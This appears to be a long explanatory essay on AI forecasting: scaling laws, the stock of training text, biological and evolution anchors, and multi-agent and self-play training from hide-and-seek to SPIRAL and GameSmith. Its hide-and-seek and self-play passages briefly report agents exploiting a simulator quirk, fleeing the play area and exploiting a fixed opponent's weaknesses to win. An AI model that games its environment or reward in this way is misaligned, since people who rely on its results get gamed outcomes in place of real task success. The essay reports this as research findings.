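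Researchers only partly understand why the loss follows power laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) used two measurable properties of language to predict how fast the loss falls with more training text. These are how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions matched small models on two collections of text. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found scaling laws in Transformers that predicted random walks on graphs, even when the data contained no power laws, so smooth scaling is weak evidence that text is special.

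### A budget of 10²⁶ operations

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The total is C = 6ND. With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so a budget of 10²⁶ operations gives

10²⁶ = 120N², and therefore N ≈ 0.9 trillion parameters and D ≈ 18 trillion tokens.

That is about 60 times as much text as GPT-3 trained on. Epoch AI's latest estimate of how much text exists is in the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first published in 2022. They estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, and after allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this comes to about 510 trillion tokens.

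Much of that text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) think that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making the model worse, and that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to three to five times as much data. They estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion and tripling it gives roughly the same estimate.

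| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Share of the effective stock | Predicted excess loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 6% | 0.09 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 14% | 0.07 |
| 10²⁸ | 9 trillion | 183 trillion | 61% | 0.04 |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 100% | 0.03 |

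*Calculated from C = 6ND, 20 tokens per parameter, and the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.*

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI, the training computation of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If the ratio of text to model size stays fixed, the text has to grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year. Starting from the 41 trillion tokens of Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025, the trend would use up the stock of 300 trillion tokens by early 2028. This calculation treats all the training computation as pretraining, which overstates the need for text. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is also 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

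Training time is also limited. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep them to about nine months at most, a limit that leading models would reach around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in computation, so once runs reach that limit, developers will need even more chips to maintain the same growth.

### One internet

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. The arithmetic above supports this in the long run, but people have often predicted too early a date. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They had counted about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated sources like books and scientific papers. Other researchers then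 found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. These findings raised the estimate about thirtyfold in two years.

Developers also choose to train on more text than they need. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve millions of customers wants a smaller model, because each answer costs less, and trains it on more text to make up for its size. At 200 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta used for Llama 3-70B, a budget of 10²⁶ operations calls for about 58 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining at 100 times the usual ratio would have used up the stock of text by 2025.

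A developer who has used all the text can still enlarge the model. At 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the corrected law predicts an excess of 0.033 bits per token. Even an infinitely large model would only reduce this to 0.015. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model in this way can provide gains equivalent to at most another hundredfold increase in computation before they level off.

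Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds it plausible that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from more pretraining somewhat. It distinguishes quantity and quality from coverage, which is whether the data include examples of a skill at all. For instance, there is plenty of code online but very little that demonstrates good taste in choosing research questions, and more web pages of the usual kind wouldn't add much.

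### Making the text go further

Repeating the text is the simplest remedy, but the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes it. Villalobos and colleagues relied on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that repetition could at most make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Reaching the top of that range would take a very large number of passes, each adding less than the last. In 2026, developers rarely trained on any text more than about four times, and they mostly repeated their best material.

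Models can write synthetic text for other models to train on, with no obvious limit on quantity. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic text had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can verify its quality on open-ended subjects, and that it lacks the variety of human writing. Forethought largely agrees. With current methods, models trained only on synthetic text often do worse than models also trained on some human text.

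Forethought's example is a new technique in AI research. Today's models learned about the Transformer from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways. If an AI system invents an equally important technique, adding its write-up to the next model's training data won't be enough. The system will also have to generate a similarly broad collection of examples, which seems possible but expensive.

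Synthetic text that only restates what a model has already learned is of little use for training its successor. It is more useful when something improves on the model's first attempt, such as longer reasoning or a program that checks the answer. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and checking is easiest in mathematics and coding, which may be why synthetic data worked there first.

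Companies can also pay people to write what is missing. Forethought mentions OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Such data can supply the intermediate steps that people usually leave out of published work. But it is hardly "easy to get", as the data condition requires, and paying a banker costs much more than collecting a web page.

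Better algorithms have probably done the most to postpone the shortage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* credits algorithms with perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

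At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget below 10²⁶ operations needs less than 18 trillion tokens, or about 6% of the effective stock. The best systems of 2026 therefore didn't have to use all the text on the internet. But Forethought warns that much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from better data, such as stricter filtering and expert demonstrations. If so, some of the progress still depends on what people know and can write down, and further progress of this kind will get harder once models catch up with the experts.

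### What the systems had achieved by late 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Many results in computer science had relied on this hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a machine-checked proof and simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

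On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that it need not. Proof-checking programs accepted a formal version, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

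No training text contained these answers. A system that starts by predicting human writing can evidently go beyond what people have written, at least where the result can be checked. But these systems also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when developers began to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

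### Horizon length and the brain

Once forecasters have an estimate of how much computation a task needs, they can use trends in budgets and chip prices to turn it into a date. The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020). Its main method estimates how much computation the human brain performs per second, assumes a model of comparable size, and uses a scaling law to find how many data points the model needs. The last ingredient is the effective horizon length. This is how long the system has to run, on average, before the feedback shows whether a change has made it better or worse. Roughly,

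training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

If a model performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs 10¹³ data points, training takes 10²⁸ operations with a horizon of one second and almost 10³³ with a horizon of one day. Predicting text has a very short horizon, because feedback arrives with every token, while a simulated career has a horizon of decades. Cotra didn't know which horizon the important abilities would need, so she spread her probability over horizons from seconds to years, with some weight on other anchors such as the computation performed by evolution. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

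*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) is a shorter calculation that builds on Cotra's work:

1. The brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 10 operations per parameter, a model that matches one second of brain activity needs 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters.
2. A model trained efficiently has to be about twice as large as one trained until it stops improving, which gives 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters.
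3. A project that spends $1 billion to $100 billion on computation could eventually afford between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ operations, if chips keep getting cheaper.

The estimate, which used the 2020 scaling law, gave a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on all but the hardest-to-train tasks, most clearly with megaprojects 20 to 50 years away. With the later figure of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model at the low end of the brain range takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which happens to equal Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The high end takes 5 × 10³⁴ operations and more than a thousand times the effective stock of text.

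Events have fit the low end much better. By 2026, AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics, although no known training run had reached even the bottom of the range of future budgets. This doesn't refute the estimate, because its brain figures were meant as upper bounds and it allowed for many abilities to arrive sooner. But it does count against long horizons. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that METR's old benchmark, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had mostly saturated. The systems that did this had received most of their feedback one token at a time before further training with reinforcement learning, and never needed anything like years of experience for each piece of feedback.

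### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett's Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, starts from a model's loss rather than a comparison with the brain. It considers a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. On human text, each token gives an ideal judge evidence equal, on average, to the model's excess loss. Odds of 10 to 1 require ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of evidence. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the corrected Chinchilla law predicts an excess loss of 0.063 nats per token, so the judge needs only about 37 tokens.

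As the excess shrinks, the judge has to read more text to tell the model's writing from a person's. If a whole scientific paper isn't enough, the model can presumably write papers as well as people can and do the thinking that goes into them. The computation needed to reach that level is therefore an upper bound on the computation this kind of work requires.

For a paper of 7,000 tokens, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.0003 nats per token, which would take 6 × 10³⁸ operations according to the corrected law. Real judges need more text than an ideal judge to spot machine writing. If they need five times as much, the estimate falls to 7 × 10³⁴ operations, and if they need fifty times as much, it falls to 2 × 10²⁹. The estimate therefore varies by more than nine orders of magnitude depending on how well people can spot machine writing, which is uncertain.

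*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) uses a bound of this kind in an imaginary debate between a skeptic and a believer. The skeptic says that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times more text than exists. With the later estimate of 300 trillion tokens, the shortfall is about 2,000 times, which is still far too large to make up. The believer replies that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model gets the right answer even one time in a hundred. Patel put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040 at 70%, and the chance that the skeptic is right at 30%.

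Three years later, Claude had written its paper on the invariant subspace problem, and the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 200 million times fewer than the upper bound of 10³⁵. This doesn't contradict the bound, but a bound so far above the computation actually needed is of very little use for predicting dates.

The bound is so high partly because its standard is too strict. To fool an ideal judge, a model has to reproduce every human habit, including commas and typos, whereas a mathematical proof can be obviously machine-written and still be correct. The loss is also a weaker guide to ability than the method assumes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that while the average loss falls smoothly, performance on particular tasks may improve, level off or get worse. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's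 article, gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, so a forecast based on that loss alone will miss the improvement.

### Forecasts of the last 18 months

Forecasts that relied on recent trends also predicted slower progress than occurred. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself was more optimistic than most in March 2025,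 but he predicted that models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Pretraining is only one of four sources of progress that Todd expected to keep working through 2028, and so far all four have. The others are reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers a question, and software that lets models act as agents.

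## Multi-agent environments

Shah named predicting language as the task that might lead to general AI, and the only other candidate he mentioned was multi-agent environments. These are simulated worlds in which several learning systems, called agents, act at the same time and affect one another's rewards. The agents generate their own experience by playing, so they don't need human writing, and a developer who wants more experience only has to buy more computation.

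The agents can also generate their own difficulty, since an agent that improves makes the task harder for its rivals. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Its example starts with one player, who places black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who competes for the territory with white stones, turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

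### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team couldn't move it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 when they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

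The agents went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders learned to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
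5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while gripping the box they were standing on.
6. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

The order follows from the incentives. A seeker that happened to push a ramp early in training gained nothing, because the hiders were out in the open. Once the hiders had shelters, pushing a ramp by chance sometimes got the seeker over a wall and earned it a reward, which reinforcement learning could build on. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, and the box riding surprised them.

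The network had only 1.6 million parameters, but reaching the fourth stage took 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, which the simulator ran in 34 hours. Training never converged when each update used a quarter as much experience.

To find out what else the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tests with the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared these hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had practiced by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at returning to the starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall.

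The fifth test was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse. They also thought this environment would probably never produce a seventh stage.

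### Social competition and human intelligence

Leibo and colleagues' manifesto for multi-agent research starts from what they call the "problem problem". An agent can only become as clever as its environment requires, and building new environments by hand is as laborious as designing video games. Natural evolution had no such bottleneck because organisms form part of each other's environment. Early photosynthesizers, for example, put oxygen into the atmosphere, and many later species evolved to depend on it.

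The manifesto also draws on a hypothesis, which it traces to Nicholas Humphrey's work in 1976, that our ancestors needed intelligence mainly to manipulate one another and climb their group's dominance hierarchy. On this account, as rivals became cleverer, everyone needed to be cleverer still, until anatomy stopped brains from getting bigger. Cotra described how a developer might imitate this by having copies of an agent compete and cooperate in many rich simulated worlds, in episodes that each last several years of the agent's time.

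If the hypothesis is right, it explains why extra intelligence kept being useful, but it doesn't show that competition reliably produces general capability. Many animals live in competitive groups, and only one lineage learned to write. Our ancestors also had hands, a long childhood and a physical world, whereas a simulated world has to be programmed. Leibo and colleagues also give cooperation a large role, and credit achievements such as the moon landings to communities and cultures rather than individuals. But a lot of what a culture has learned is in its writing, so this part of their argument also favors training on text.

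Competition can also keep giving agents new challenges without making them any better. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. An agent that forgets how to beat old strategies can fall into the same cycle in a more complicated game, so successful systems usually also play against a varied collection of their earlier versions. The risk also depends on the game. Chess and Go allow so many strategies that self-play in them (the best-known case is AlphaZero) seems to keep producing new ideas.

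### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The largest early attempts used commercial video games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI Five trained by self-play for ten months, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its more than 100 characters.

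DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in the same year, ahead of 99.8% of ranked human players. It first learned by imitating recorded human games, then trained in a league where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. This was meant to keep the main agents from cycling through the same strategies.

Cotra estimated that OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 7,000 years of play and AlphaStar on 400,000, whereas professional players usually train for a few years. By a similar estimate, GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. OpenAI Five therefore needed more than twice as much experience as GPT-3 to learn one game, while GPT-3 learned at least a little about nearly everything people write about.

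Cotra noted that OpenAI Five was superb at fast combat but mediocre at strategy over a whole match of Dota 2, and that its combat was good enough to make up for its strategy. It could therefore win without being good at every skill the game seems to require.

Neither system could do anything outside its game. Their skill also depended on the goal staying the same, which is a bigger problem than their inability to answer questions in English, since they had no way to receive them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents of this kind could cope with new maps and new opponents but could fail completely when their goal changed.

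### XLand and AdA

Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind responded by varying the goal as well. Their environment, XLand, is a three-dimensional world with ramps, floors at different heights, and movable objects in four shapes and three colors. A program generates the landscape and gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as being near or on something, holding it, or seeing it. If one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen, the game is hide-and-seek. Other combinations give cooperative games, or games that mix cooperation and competition.

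The agents saw the world in the first person and read their own goal, but not anyone else's. Training combined three processes on different timescales:

- Over seconds, reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's network.
- Over hours, the system changed which tasks each agent trained on, so that they were neither too easy nor too hard.
- Over days, the best agent of one generation became a teacher and an opponent for the next.

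After five generations and about 700,000 different games, the final agent could score in every test task that a person could have solved. The test tasks, none of which it had trained on, included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Its median score was 112% on a scale set by a fixed group of previously trained agents, and it scored at least 82% on nine out of ten tasks.

In XLand, performance fell by about 65% in one comparison when the researchers removed the method for choosing suitable tasks. An agent trained from scratch on a fixed mixture of tasks, without any of the special methods for the early stages, learned nothing useful. The researchers had to build much of the curriculum themselves, so an autocurriculum may not arise just because several agents share a world.

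With further training, the agent could also learn difficult new XLand tasks on which training from scratch often failed completely. Stooke and colleagues consider this a small amount of training, because 100 million steps took only half an hour. At XLand's speed of 900 steps in two minutes, however, 100 million steps amount to about five months of continuous play.

AdA, the successor to this agent, could learn new tasks in minutes instead of months. It gets several attempts at an unfamiliar task and improves by remembering what happened in the earlier ones. Its parameters stay fixed, as GPT-3's do when it picks up a task from examples in its input. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks that it had not been trained on. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people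 did, especially over the first few attempts.

AdA is the best evidence that a simulated world can produce a general skill, in this case learning by experiment. It is weaker evidence for multi-agent training, because the main version trained alone, and a large variety of tasks was apparently enough without any rivals. A separate agent trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks.

### Does winning require general ability?

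Whether a multi-agent environment meets the difficulty condition depends on the opponents. Reliably outdoing capable people at business, politics and research in the real world would take general capability, but the agent would have to compete at human speed, so the environment would fail the data condition. In self-play, the opponents are only as capable as the agent, so it can win half its games indefinitely while it and its opponents remain stupid.

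Self-play therefore rewards mastery of the simulator. The box-riding seekers, for example, exploited a quirk in how the simulator handled movement, and some hiders fled the play area behind a screen of boxes. These solutions were clever but would be useless in a world with different physics. A text predictor also learns quirks, such as typos and cookie notices, but its data includes much of what people know about the real world, while a simulator includes only what its programmers put in.

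XLand's agents generalized to new combinations of the relations, shapes and landscapes they had trained on. Training on hide-and-seek gave agents little advantage, even in tests with familiar boxes and ramps. Neither experiment tested whether the training helped with work outside the simulator, such as operating a real machine or understanding a document.

A richer simulator might produce more general agents, and nobody has shown that the approach stops working at some level of richness. But researchers have to build that simulator, so they still face the problem problem. An autocurriculum saves them from inventing each challenge separately, but not from inventing a world in which the interesting challenges are possible.

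### The price of repeating evolution

We know of one case in which competition among agents in a rich world did lead to general capability. Cotra used it to estimate how much computation would be enough if nothing cheaper worked. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. For most of the past billion years, the typical animal with neurons was tiny, so Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's brain performed about as much computation as a nematode worm's. She also assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10,000 each. A billion years is very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so

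10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the figure at 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own text gives 10⁴¹. Even the lower number is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. If training runs kept growing fivefold each year, they would take another 20 years to reach it.

Cotra meant this as a generous estimate of what would suffice. But as Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a 2023 review of the criticisms, it counts the computation done by animals, from the first ones with neurons to modern humans, and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the oceans, weather, plants and bodies that made up their environment. Cotra thought it likely, but not certain, that the brains would take more computation than the surroundings. This is reasonable for a game like hide-and-seek, but less obviously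 so for a planet. A developer could leave out most of the planet, but would have to guess which parts intelligence depended on. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the true bound may be vastly higher.

The estimate also assumes that a second run of evolution would produce human-level intelligence again. That it happened once doesn't show it was likely, because we could only be asking the question on a planet where it had happened. If it took extraordinary luck, a developer might have to repeat the whole process many times.

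Other considerations suggest a lower compute requirement. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, and most of those 10⁴¹ operations took place in worms. A developer could start with larger brains, select for intelligence directly, and let each agent learn far more within its lifetime. Better algorithms would also reduce the requirement. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten identifies this as her biggest mistake, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year. But the faster rate is for frontier AI, which mostly means language models, so it may not apply to simulated evolution.

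The evolution estimate therefore suggests that multi-agent training from scratch might work with a very large amount of compute, though the amount needed could be much larger or smaller than estimated. It doesn't establish that such training is practical. By comparison, the systems that had solved famous mathematical problems by late 2026 were first trained on text.

### Signals that people can use

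If agents could invent their own language, they might acquire some of the benefits of text without human writing. Agents that have to cooperate learn to send each other useful signals, and Baker and colleagues cite several examples. In one, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put agents in a simple world of landmarks and let them exchange abstract symbols. The agents learned to combine symbols for actions, places and one another, a little like words in a sentence.

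People can work out such a code when it is small, but they don't learn much from it. Its vocabulary covers whatever affects the agents' rewards, which here is who should go to which landmark. The symbols are also arbitrary, so another training run may produce different ones, and nothing pushes either code toward English. We could learn something new from the signals only if the agents' world contained something we didn't already know about.

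The same difficulty affects strategy in games where players have to cooperate. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so success depends on understanding what the others expect. Researchers at Meta trained an agent entirely by self-play on a version without negotiation. They found that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, because it had learned good conventions that those agents didn't follow.

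Meta's Cicero (2022) started from human language instead. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model combined with a separate planning algorithm that played Diplomacy at a human level. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves, while the language model, which had learned from messages in human games, wrote the negotiations. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average. Cicero's developers wanted it to win at Diplomacy and didn't try to show that playing made it better at anything else.

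### Language models that play themselves

Liu and colleagues tested this in SPIRAL by having pretrained language models play three text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a simple trading game, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a move. Training then made everything the winning side had written more likely and everything the losing side had written less likely.

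The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so some wins are weak evidence of good reasoning. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting from each result the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

Training lasted 400 steps, with 128 samples per step. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involved games. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

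| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

*Average percentage scores on eight reasoning tests, from Liu and colleagues (SPIRAL).*

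A gain of ten points in mathematics and science from three simple games is remarkable. But the gains were much smaller for the last two models, which had already been trained further after pretraining. The last one, which had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, gained only 1.4 points.

Training against random opponents failed. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to exploit the fixed opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the autocurriculum kept the games from becoming easy, and the win rate stayed between 50% and 52% throughout.

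It is harder to say what the models learned. Liu and colleagues had another language model look for three habits in the reasoning. Splitting a problem into cases appeared in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These habits are useful in both games and mathematics, but Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 43.4, nearly the full gain. The game probably taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned from text, since a game with three cards can't teach algebra or chemistry. Reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters did the same for Morris and colleagues.

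### How much comes from the games?

Later work has made the effect look less certain. The SPIRAL paper reported that training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition mathematics problems, from 42% to 62%. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same model, and the score fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems. The rerun did produce a large gain on another mathematics test.

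Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins can teach game-specific tricks, such as "King beats Queen", along with reasoning that applies elsewhere. They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was and whether it developed from turn to turn, and adjusted the reward accordingly. This raised the AMC-23 score to 60%. The score on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, rose from 10% to 20%, but that is an increase from three problems to six. The method gives up some of the independence from text that made self-play attractive, because the reward now depends partly on ratings from a model trained on text.

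Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative controls in *GameSmith*. They first trained a small model to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, playing games against itself, and then let the small model play against itself. They also tried imitation on the same number of tokens from ordinary logic, mathematics and spatial reasoning problems.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on 13 reasoning tests |
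|---|---|
| No further training | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating its play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating its solutions to problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitating its play in GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

*Percentage scores from Li and colleagues (GameSmith).*

Imitating solutions to ordinary problems accounted for 15.3 of the 19.4 points gained. Games added 1.7 points, and self-play another 2.4. On the three other models tested, self-play added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points after imitation. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than games by 5.8 points. Imitating moves without the reasoning behind them made every model much worse, so the benefit came from the larger model's written reasoning.

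These numbers may understate the value of games, because the game data needed no answers from people, while the ordinary problems came from datasets with known answers. But the main comparisons leave out an obvious alternative to self-play, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatic checks. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the last 2.4 points came from having an opponent or just from more practice with a reward.

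GameSmith is also relevant to the data condition. A game can supply endless matches, but Li and colleagues found that scores stopped improving after about 1,000 examples of the larger model's play. Adding new kinds of games helped more. With the number of examples fixed, the average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. The supply of useful data therefore depends on the supply of different games, which had already limited both SPIRAL and MARSHAL, a similar system.

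GameSmith uses language models to solve this problem, which Leibo and colleagues had hoped interaction between agents would be enough to solve. One model writes the rules of a new game, and another turns them into code. A third, from a different model family, programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects any game on which the two versions disagree. The system produced 26 new games from three templates. The models could do this because they had learned about games and programming from text written by people.

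This evidence supports multi-agent training as an addition to text prediction. To rival text prediction, multi-agent training would have to give a network with no pretraining on human data abilities that carry over to tasks outside the game. Experiments that started from scratch, like hide-and-seek and XLand, haven't shown this, and the ones that did improve reasoning started with a language model.

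Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, two of the four people who wrote the manifesto, may have come to see the role of multi-agent interaction differently. They also co-wrote Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which discusses large groups of interacting agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The report also suggests that data AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world could make up for a shortage of good human data. Both proposals start with systems that are already highly capable, so they leave open whether agents could become that capable by competing from scratch.

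## Reinforcement learning, with and without a language model to start from

Reinforcement learning can start from a random network, as in hide-and-seek, or from a language model, as in SPIRAL. Neither approach needs rivals. A system can learn from scratch by acting alone in an environment, or a developer can reward a language model for solving problems that a computer can check. People who favor learning from scratch expect it to replace text prediction, whereas rewarding a language model has so far been a stage that comes after text prediction.

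### AlphaZero

The best evidence for learning from scratch is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018. Given only the rules, it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat the strongest existing programs at all three. For any position, its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win, but both outputs are meaningless before training.

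AlphaZero improves on the network's guesses by searching. Before each move of a training game, it explores 800 lines of play. At every position along a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

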